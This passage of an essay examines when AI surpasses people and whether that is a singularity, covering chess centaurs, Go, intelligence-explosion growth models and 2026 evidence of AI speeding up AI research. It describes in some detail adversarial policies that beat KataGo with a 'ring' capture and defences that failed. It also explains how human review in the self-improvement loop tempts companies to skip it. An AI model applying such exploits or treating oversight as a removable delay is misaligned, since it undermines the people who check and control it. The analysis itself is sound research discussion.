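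The centaurs' lead may have been smaller than this suggests. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan used a later, stronger engine to evaluate 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked the performances by how often players chose the move the engine rated best, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by the average size of their errors.

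Whatever lead centaurs had did not last. In a 2017 freestyle event, an engine playing alone finished first and the best centaur finished third. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says the human's main job had been to decide which program to trust when they disagreed. Researchers have since built a system that switches between up to ten chess programs by itself, and it plays better than AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, does alone.

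Human skill continued to matter longest in correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may legally use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he used to win by out-researching his opponents. In one game he found a move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines of the day to detect. Engines based on neural networks have since eliminated most of those weaknesses. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses, whereas Edwards needed a margin of only two, and one of his wins came from a clerical error.

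*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games in the next final were draws. The other ten were wins only because one player, a former champion, died during the event, and ten people shared the title. By August 2026 the final after that was 54 per cent complete, and every finished game had been drawn, according to the following year's report (Tani, 2026). These draws mean that no human player's contribution is large enough to win a game. They don't prove that the players contribute nothing, since every finalist has an engine and all of them might be helping their engines equally.

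Machines therefore passed the best unaided person at chess in 1997, or by 2004 on a more cautious reading, and passed people assisted by engines between 2008 and the early 2020s. The average player was losing to programs well before any of these dates. Since the dates for a game with fixed rules vary by up to a quarter of a century depending on the standard, a date for "science" or "law" means little without a stated standard.

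The right standard for superhuman performance depends on what the date of reaching it will be used for. An employer deciding whether to automate a job cares whether AI outperforms the median professional. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to beat the cleverest individual. The hardest standard is to outperform people working with tools, because AI meets it only when adding a person no longer improves the result. By that standard, AI in mammography in 2026 is about where it was in chess in 2005, when adding a person still improved the result.

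### Average play and worst play

These comparisons all use average results, but a program with an excellent average can still fail badly in situations it rarely meets. The clearest demonstration comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the attacker learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat one particular opponent rather than to play Go well. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it could not inspect the network's internal numbers. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

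The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

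They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second attacker with a more serious exploit. It steers the game so that KataGo forms a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware.

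The attacker loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring was already forming. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and new attackers beat all of them. The first was more of the same practice, which later versions of KataGo had received. The second was nine rounds of training in which an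 attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's older type of network.

| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None (no search) | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
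| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo with more ring practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo with more ring practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

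Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The differences between them look slight to a person, and beginners can learn to defend against them all. One attack of a different kind induced the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched only 512 positions.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes the two types. In positions from 24 of the original attack games, it cut the attack's chance of success from 70 per cent to 24 per cent. But these were old attacks, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is fairly easy to defend against. An attacker trained against the new defence would be a harder test.

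Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. None of the programs they tested qualified, so by this worst-case standard AI had not fully passed people at Go, eight years after a program beat one of the world's best players. The test is arguably unfair to KataGo, because the attackers trained on enormous numbers of games against an opponent that could not learn from its losses. Nobody can train against a professional that way, and a professional might have exploitable habits too. But a professional who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game, and that ability is part of what makes people reliable.

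The worst case matters more in domains with opponents. A mammography program has no opponent trying to fool it, so a hospital mostly needs to know its average performance. In computer security, finance or war, opponents will look for the equivalent of the ring, and a high average could be misleading.

### Is a crossing a singularity?

Even if everyone agreed on the boundary and the standard, and AI had clearly passed people in some domain, whether that counts as a singularity would depend on which of the three usual meanings is meant: acceleration, unpredictability or self-improvement. AI's progress in chess and Go fits each of them a little.

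Change in Go did speed up for a time. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "tension", which is how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one place affects the others. Tension was roughly level until 2007 and began to climb after 2008, when Go programs were improving but were still far weaker than professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and then settled at a higher level than before. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change. If it did, AI brought a burst of new ideas, after which play settled into a new normal instead of changing ever faster.

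Performance in a single field may have a ceiling. The drawn games in correspondence chess suggest that top play is close to one, since even a perfect player cannot force a win if the game is a draw with best play. Mammography may have a ceiling too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares several programs tested on Norwegian scans. On a scale where 1 means that a program always ranks scans with cancer above scans without it, they all scored between 0.92 and 0.93. The researchers suggest that this could be the most AI can achieve alone, perhaps because a scan contains only so much information. Acceleration without limit would require either a field without a ceiling or gains that carry over into other fields.

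Unpredictability suits a single field better, since the machine's moves are hard to foresee and the date of the crossing can be too. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and experts expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away when AlphaGo won in March 2016. But Vinge meant that nobody could say what the world would be like afterwards. In chess that was easy to say, and the crossing made the game's future more predictable in the respect that matters most. Kasparov, quoted in the review *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, says that machines will be better than people at chess for the rest of human history, and that the years of real competition are "a tiny dot on the historical timeline".

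Self-improvement can also happen within one field, though Deep Blue's engineers improved it by hand. AlphaZero, as Ju and colleagues describe it, plays games against itself while searching ahead, trains its network to predict the moves selected by the search and the winner of each game, and then uses the improved network to play better games. Repeating this loop took it to superhuman level without learning from human games. However, the loop improves the program's play, not its method of learning. KataGo learns far more efficiently than earlier programs of this kind because people redesigned the training, whereas Good's intelligence explosion requires the machine to do the redesigning. Self-play may also have caused the ring problem, since Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program that plays only against itself stops exploring.

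The critics' main complaint is about consequences, since hospitals, factories and laboratories carried on as before after Deep Blue won. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already given a reason to expect this in 1988, when he observed that it is fairly easy to make computers play games such as draughts at an adult level, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Wood argues in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* that a transition in one area of life is at most a "singularity" with a small s. Chess fails at least the first two of his four conditions for the capitalised Singularity, which are a radical break in human history, AI that is comprehensively more intelligent than people, a transition of a decade at most, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee.

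Defenders of the domain-by-domain conception reply with Robinson's complaint that people discount each achievement once a machine has managed it. This old complaint also appears in *Machines Who Think*, where the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that people stop treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that people tend to dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand it.

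The habit is real, but the reply addresses whether chess takes intelligence, while the critics are asking what changed when machines mastered it. Someone can fully admire Deep Blue and still notice that little changed outside chess. Some discounting is also just learning. Before 1997, a reasonable person could believe that only a generally intelligent machine could beat Kasparov, and Deep Blue showed that this was false. To tell honest revision from excuse-making, people would have to write down what they expect a crossing to change before it happens.

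Edwards calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine and predicts that accountants, doctors, lawyers and even taxi drivers will come under strain within a decade. If they do, the cause will almost certainly be other systems, some of which use related methods, rather than chess engines.

### Adding crossings up

Even if no single crossing is enough for a singularity, many together might be. Musk relies on this kind of sum when he infers a singularity from many superhuman skills, but the total depends on how one divides the domains. Suppose a list contains ten domains and AI has passed people in four, including mathematics. If we divide mathematics into ten branches and count each as crossed, the list has nineteen domains and AI has passed people in thirteen. The share has risen from 40 to 68 per cent, although no machine has improved.

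Weighting each domain by the wages people earn in it would prevent this, because dividing a field doesn't change its total wages. But wages leave out unpaid work such as bringing up children. Wages also tend to fall in a field that machines take over, so the domains where AI had already surpassed people would count for less and less.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject attempts to say when machines surpass people. They argue that the word "surpass" implies a single scale of intelligence for people and machines, and that no such scale exists. Human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, which learns constantly by acting in the world, while a language model has no body or needs but has absorbed more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. The model is far better than people at some tasks and fails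 at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer.

The Go experiments make this objection stronger than Riemer and Peter do. Amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so even one game with fixed rules has no complete ranking of players. The usual ranking still works among players who are trying to play well, and the circle appears only because someone built a program to exploit a single opponent. Still, it shows that a claim to be "better at Go" has to specify the opponents.

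The objection still doesn't rule out superintelligence. As Felten replied to Kelly, a machine that is ahead on every dimension is ahead overall. The lack of a single scale is a problem only when machines lead in some domains and trail in others. That has been true in every case so far, and it is also true in every case that adding up partial crossings is supposed to settle.

"Every domain" is therefore one threshold that isn't arbitrary, and it is the one Good used. Its drawback is that a single remaining skill, however unimportant, can postpone the singularity indefinitely. Another possible threshold depends on a domain's effects rather than on how many domains machines are superhuman in. If machines could do all of AI research without people, that might matter more than superhuman ability in many other domains, because it could speed up progress in the rest.

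There may be no sharp threshold between these two lines. The difference is still real, just as a full head of hair differs from a bald one even though no single lost hair makes a man bald. But a vague threshold doesn't support Musk's inference. Being superhuman at Go and at reading mammograms is just having those two skills, unless the same system has both or progress in one brings progress in the other.

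## The single-event conception: AI that improves AI

Unlike a program that gets better at Go or mammography, a program that gets better at AI research produces better programs, which may read scans, design drugs or do more AI research. The single-event conception relies on this ability as the common cause that connects one crossing to the rest.

### Good's argument

Good needed only three sentences for the argument, and he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Many people have questioned it since, as Yudkowsky (2013) remarks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. With the steps that Good left implicit written out, the argument has four premises:

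1. People will build a machine that is better than any human at designing AI.
2. That machine can design one that is better still at designing AI, and so can each successor.
3. The gains don't shrink, and the steps don't lengthen, so much that the process stalls before machines are far ahead of people.
4. Progress in designing AI raises AI's ability in nearly every other field.

The conclusion is that AI will far surpass people in nearly all fields soon after they build the first such machine.

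Good's version hardly needs premise 4, because his ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses people at every intellectual activity before the explosion begins. For the same reason, it can't explain why surpassing people in one domain should be connected to surpassing them in others. A more informative version starts from a machine that surpasses people only at AI research. This version needs premise 4, that the output of AI research raises ability in other domains.

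Better AI research could raise ability in other fields by producing one general system that improves at law and chemistry as it improves at designing AI, provided that skill carries over between fields. It could also make specialist systems for any field quick and cheap to build, as Drexler expected. Either route might still miss some fields. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, writes in a 2026 paper on the mathematics of self-improvement that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might not succeed where nobody has a clear way to grade the answers. Progress in AI research could then keep accelerating while some other fields lagged behind.

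### Staggered crossings, then one event

Starting from AI research alone also allows a hybrid view. On this view, AI passes people in different fields at different times, as the domain-by-domain conception holds, until it passes them at AI research. It then passes them in the remaining fields in quick succession, because AI that improves AI speeds up progress in all of them. AI passed people at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, both before that point, so the 19-year gap is not evidence against a later single event.

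The hybrid view predicts that the time between crossings will shrink abruptly once machines take over AI research. If crossings in other fields kept arriving at the old pace after that, the view would be wrong.

The size of the single event would depend on when machines surpass people at AI research relative to other fields. If this happens before they surpass people in most of law, medicine and engineering, the event covers most skilled work. If AI research is one of the last fields in which they surpass people, the event covers little, and the history as a whole looks like a series of separate changes in each domain.

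AI research also consists of many tasks, including writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try, so machines may take it over gradually. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, suggest a way to date the transition. They compare how much 1 per cent more AI labour would speed up AI progress with how much 1 per cent more human labour would. The transition begins when the AI effect exceeds a tenth of the human effect, and ends when it exceeds nine-tenths. They think this could take anything from months to decades. If it took decades, the gaps between crossings would shrink too slowly for anyone to identify a single event.

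### A model of the feedback

Premise 3 is a claim about growth, and one equation can express it. Let A be the level of AI software, such as how much useful research a fixed stock of chips can do when running it. Suppose that A's growth rate, the percentage by which it rises each month, is proportional to A^e. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the exponent e makes a large difference:

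| e | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 121 months |

When e is 0, growth is exponential. When e is below 0, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When e is 0.2, the doubling times 6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … add up to 6/(1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 46 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the curve approaches a vertical line at month 46, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Nobody expects A to become infinite, but the model could still fit well for a long time before something stops the growth. Yudkowsky describes three outcomes broadly similar to these cases, which he calls an intelligence "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion", though in his fizzle the gains soon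 almost cease.

Ord adapts a model by the economist Charles Jones that shows what determines e. In one form of the model, A's growth rate is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β), where L is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. As long as people do the research, L does not depend on A, and growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). So e equals λ − β, which is positive if the extra research effort more than makes up for the extra difficulty of finding ideas.

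Researchers use historical data to estimate the ratio λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, and e is positive when this ratio exceeds 1. According to Davidson and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI found values from 0.8 to 3.5 in several areas of AI. Davidson and Houlden, adjusting for other kinds of AI progress, estimate a ratio of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), a ratio of 1.2 makes e about 0.17, close to the example in the table. At the ends of the range, e would be −1.5 or 0.7, so these estimates do not establish whether e is positive.

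This model also leaves out part of Good's idea. The variable A measures efficiency, so as it grows, there are more researchers of the same quality, which Ord calls a labour explosion. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Three loops with different delays

AI might improve chip technology and chip production as well as software, and Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop for each. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other programs. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, and the better chips run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. The table gives the room for growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for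 how efficiently software uses it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% | About 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% | A further 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A further 10^5 times on Earth |

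The probabilities are the researchers' own judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. In their summary, Davidson and colleagues call acceleration from software alone more likely than not, but in their analysis they put its probability at about 50 per cent.

They expect AI to take over software first because the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research is more varied, depends on knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and needs physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it requires advanced robots. The loops also differ in how quickly their results feed back. For example, factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks but might need about a year to print as many chips as already exist.

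If the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, an intelligence explosion could still follow when the other loops join in. But the more loops an explosion needs, the less it resembles a single event. By the time machines can run the entire chip industry, they can already mine, build and repair things, so they must have surpassed people in many physical domains. The explosion is supposed to be the common cause of machines surpassing people in each domain, but it would then begin only after they had done so in many of them.

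The delays also create a problem for the growth model. Software has room to grow by a factor of 10^13, or about 43 doublings. With e at 0.2, the last doubling would take about 13 hours, but training a new model takes months.

### The time round the loop

Ord asks what growth needs to reach a vertical asymptote when each step takes time. He first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching one. If A rises at speed f(A), the time A takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A). This integral is finite when f(A) is A^1.2, as in the example with e at 0.2. When f(A) is A × log A, the growth rate still rises without limit, but the integral is infinite. A then grows as the exponential of an exponential and remains finite at every date.

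In continuous models such growth is a rare borderline case, but Ord points out that self-improvement happens in steps. A system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite by that date however large the gains are, even if every cycle squares A.

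An asymptote requires that the generation times add up to a finite total over infinitely many cycles and that the gains add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly. Their sum is infinite, and larger gains can't make up for that. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, and then even adding the same amount to A in every cycle is enough. Ord's illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, who imagined AI researchers taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling took two years, the faster researchers would need one year for the second and six months for the third, and the process would reach infinity after four years.

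Growth is much slower when the system improves in steps rather than continuously. In a stepwise version of the example with e at 0.2, the system improves only once every three months, each time by its speed of improvement at the start of the period multiplied by three months. After 45 months, the continuous version has grown by a factor of nearly 50 million and the stepwise version by a factor of about 800, though the stepwise version is still growing faster than exponentially.

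Yudkowsky describes a real example from nuclear physics. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. The number would have doubled every tenth of a second if the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had multiplied by the same factor on their own.

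The length of an improvement cycle in AI varies widely. AI can redesign a scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the main stage of training, takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord thinks the fast cycles would soon stop yielding improvements if nothing else changed, and that every cycle has some minimum length. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. It would start as exponential at human speed, become faster than exponential while cycles shorten, return to exponential at machine speed when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

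Progress could be fast enough to cause concern even without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, a year would bring a decade of progress. The single-event conception needs AI's progress to be fast and general enough for the remaining crossings to come close together, which doesn't require an asymptote.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but disputes that growth would then accelerate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and becomes infinite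 at 18 months. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model of world population that, projected forward, predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population had grown as the model described for much of the century, but then growth slowed.

Thorstad also argues that research usually slows down. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more. He adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

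The growth model already includes this effect, as β, and the chip figures show why it doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings. If transistor numbers doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over the same period, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues give the same ratio for computing power per dollar. In a loop where chips did the research, a ratio of five would be well above the 1 required for acceleration, even though each new idea took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. However, the comparison makes acceleration look easier than it would be, because the historical effort included money and equipment as well as thought.

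A similar exchange took place in the comments on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper. One commenter said that standard economic models predict growth towards an asymptote despite strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and that output can buy more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, but listed them as one of several reasons for doubt and found the best-known arguments for the hypothesis too weak to overcome those reasons. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who has to provide the evidence. The estimates of λ/β are the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for, but they are too uncertain to favour either side much.

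Thorstad's other main objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Training a better AI depends on algorithms, data, chips and energy, and any of these could be the slow part. Commenters on Harris's summary answered that these inputs can replace one another. A company that runs short of data can generate some with extra computing power, or look for algorithms that need less data. This works up to a point, but algorithms can't replace computing power altogether, and new chip factories take years to build. Bottlenecks probably rule out the kind of growth in Bostrom's model. They are weaker evidence against a single event, since a tenfold speed-up is enough for Ord's decade of progress in a year.

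Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in Elo ratings at chess and Go, and similarly modest gains in weather forecasting and protein folding. Ord's paper contains a reply to the chess and Go examples. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength, the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in those odds, and it's unclear which is the natural measure of strength.

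Thorstad and Ord agree that short-term evidence is limited. The philosopher David Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person to defend the idea that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionally more intelligent machine. Thorstad objects that one moment in history can't show what happens over a long series of improvements. Ord proves a version of this for his models, in which no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth has an asymptote. A short run of disappointing results therefore couldn't rule one out.

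### The evidence of 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of the company's progress in pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

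Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

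This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster, but weaker evidence that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power it had not yet used. That would produce a sharp bend without any help from AI. The data alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but later data could. If AI is driving a feedback loop, the line should keep getting steeper even after OpenAI has used up any backlog of research and computing power.

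The sevenfold figure also depends on comparison with an earlier trend that was nearly flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over those years, mostly through training after pretraining. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Because loss didn't capture most of the progress before 2026, the sevenfold figure can't show that AI as a whole now improves seven times as fast.

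The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and Ord has publicly worried that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Indices that combine many tests of ability show no matching break. To explain this mismatch, METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The test text also consists of code, so the record can't establish that progress was equally fast in other fields, which premise 4 requires.

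Evidence about the cause comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the other main findings, that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change and that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year.

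Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The figure also falls to 1.4 when the evaluators include models from all developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a further objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company's progress therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's change may have come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes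 other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But this explanation doesn't account for what METR's staff saw inside the company in 2026.

Even if METR is right about the cause, faster research need not keep accelerating. AI tools that permanently doubled researchers' output would produce one bend and then steady progress at the new rate. A positive e requires each improvement in AI to shorten the next doubling further. One bend at OpenAI and another at Anthropic could be the start of a feedback loop or just a single step up. Some observers have extrapolated anyway. One such projection, in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, has Anthropic's model Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

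The sources of progress also matter for premise 4. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the best public data and methods from each year. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models follow the same pattern, the case for a common cause is somewhat weaker, because a better training method can help in every field at once, while better data may help mainly in the fields it covers.

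### What people still do

AI already does much of the labour in AI research. In September 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that OpenAI's researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. Research isn't necessarily about four times as fast as a result, because the machine work may go to tasks that nobody would otherwise have done or that weren't delaying the research.

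People still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as real progress, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. The article quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who described the stage reached in October 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Axios described much the same division of labour in August 2026. However, the experiments may no longer be clearly human work. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

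People also decide whether the next cycle goes ahead. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on levels of loss that they won't pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures and writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He warns that a limit on loss alone is incomplete because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

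In Ord's terms, every human decision inside the loop sets a minimum generation time. If people take a week to check each new system before it may build the next, there can be no more than 52 generations a year, however fast the machines work. This delay gives companies a reason to remove the check. When a cycle takes three months, a week of human review is less than a tenth of it. If the machines' share shrinks to a day, the review takes up seven-eighths of the cycle, and a company that skips it can complete cycles eight times as fast as one that doesn't.

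## Whether skill in one domain carries over to others

Good's argument requires AI research to raise ability in nearly every other field. That is easiest to believe if transfer is strong, meaning that training or progress in one domain improves performance in another. If the training that makes a model better at mathematics also makes it better at law and medicine, the model may pass people in all three within a short time. But if it helps only with mathematics, developers have to improve the model in each field separately, and it passes people in the three fields at more widely spaced times.

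Weak transfer wouldn't rule out a single event, because automated research could still make separate specialists cheap to build. Strong transfer could make the crossings in different domains happen at about the same time, even if people still did all the research. AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes a version of this, which the researcher Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn", in which a system quickly learns to apply its abilities in many domains. Such a jump doesn't require self-improvement. The comparison is with human intelligence, which turned out to work for physics and software engineering although natural selection never trained anyone in either.

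### Tasks that seemed to need a whole mind

AI researchers call a task AI-complete if they think only a fully general machine could do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a very large class, because each of those problems can provably be translated into the NP-complete one. If some task were AI-complete in this strict sense, a machine that mastered it could do everything else too, and the singularity would be a single event, reached when a machine mastered that task.

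But nobody has found a way to convert other problems into any supposedly AI-complete task. There is no known way to turn running a hospital into a game of chess, for example, so the label has only ever been a hunch. Until about 2013, the usual examples were computer vision, understanding language, and handling unexpected events while solving a real-world problem. Programs now find tumours on mammograms but can do almost nothing else. Chess had a similar reputation until Deep Blue. Some people thought winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would require a general reasoner, but in 2024 DeepMind came within a point of the gold-medal score with two specialised mathematics programs.

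Language is a partial exception. The programs that handle it best are also the most general ones anyone has built. A model that can hold a conversation can usually also write code and answer medical questions. Such a model still can't do everything, so language wasn't AI-complete in the strict sense. But people who thought language was special were partly right, unlike those who thought the same of chess.

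### Many tools or a few insights

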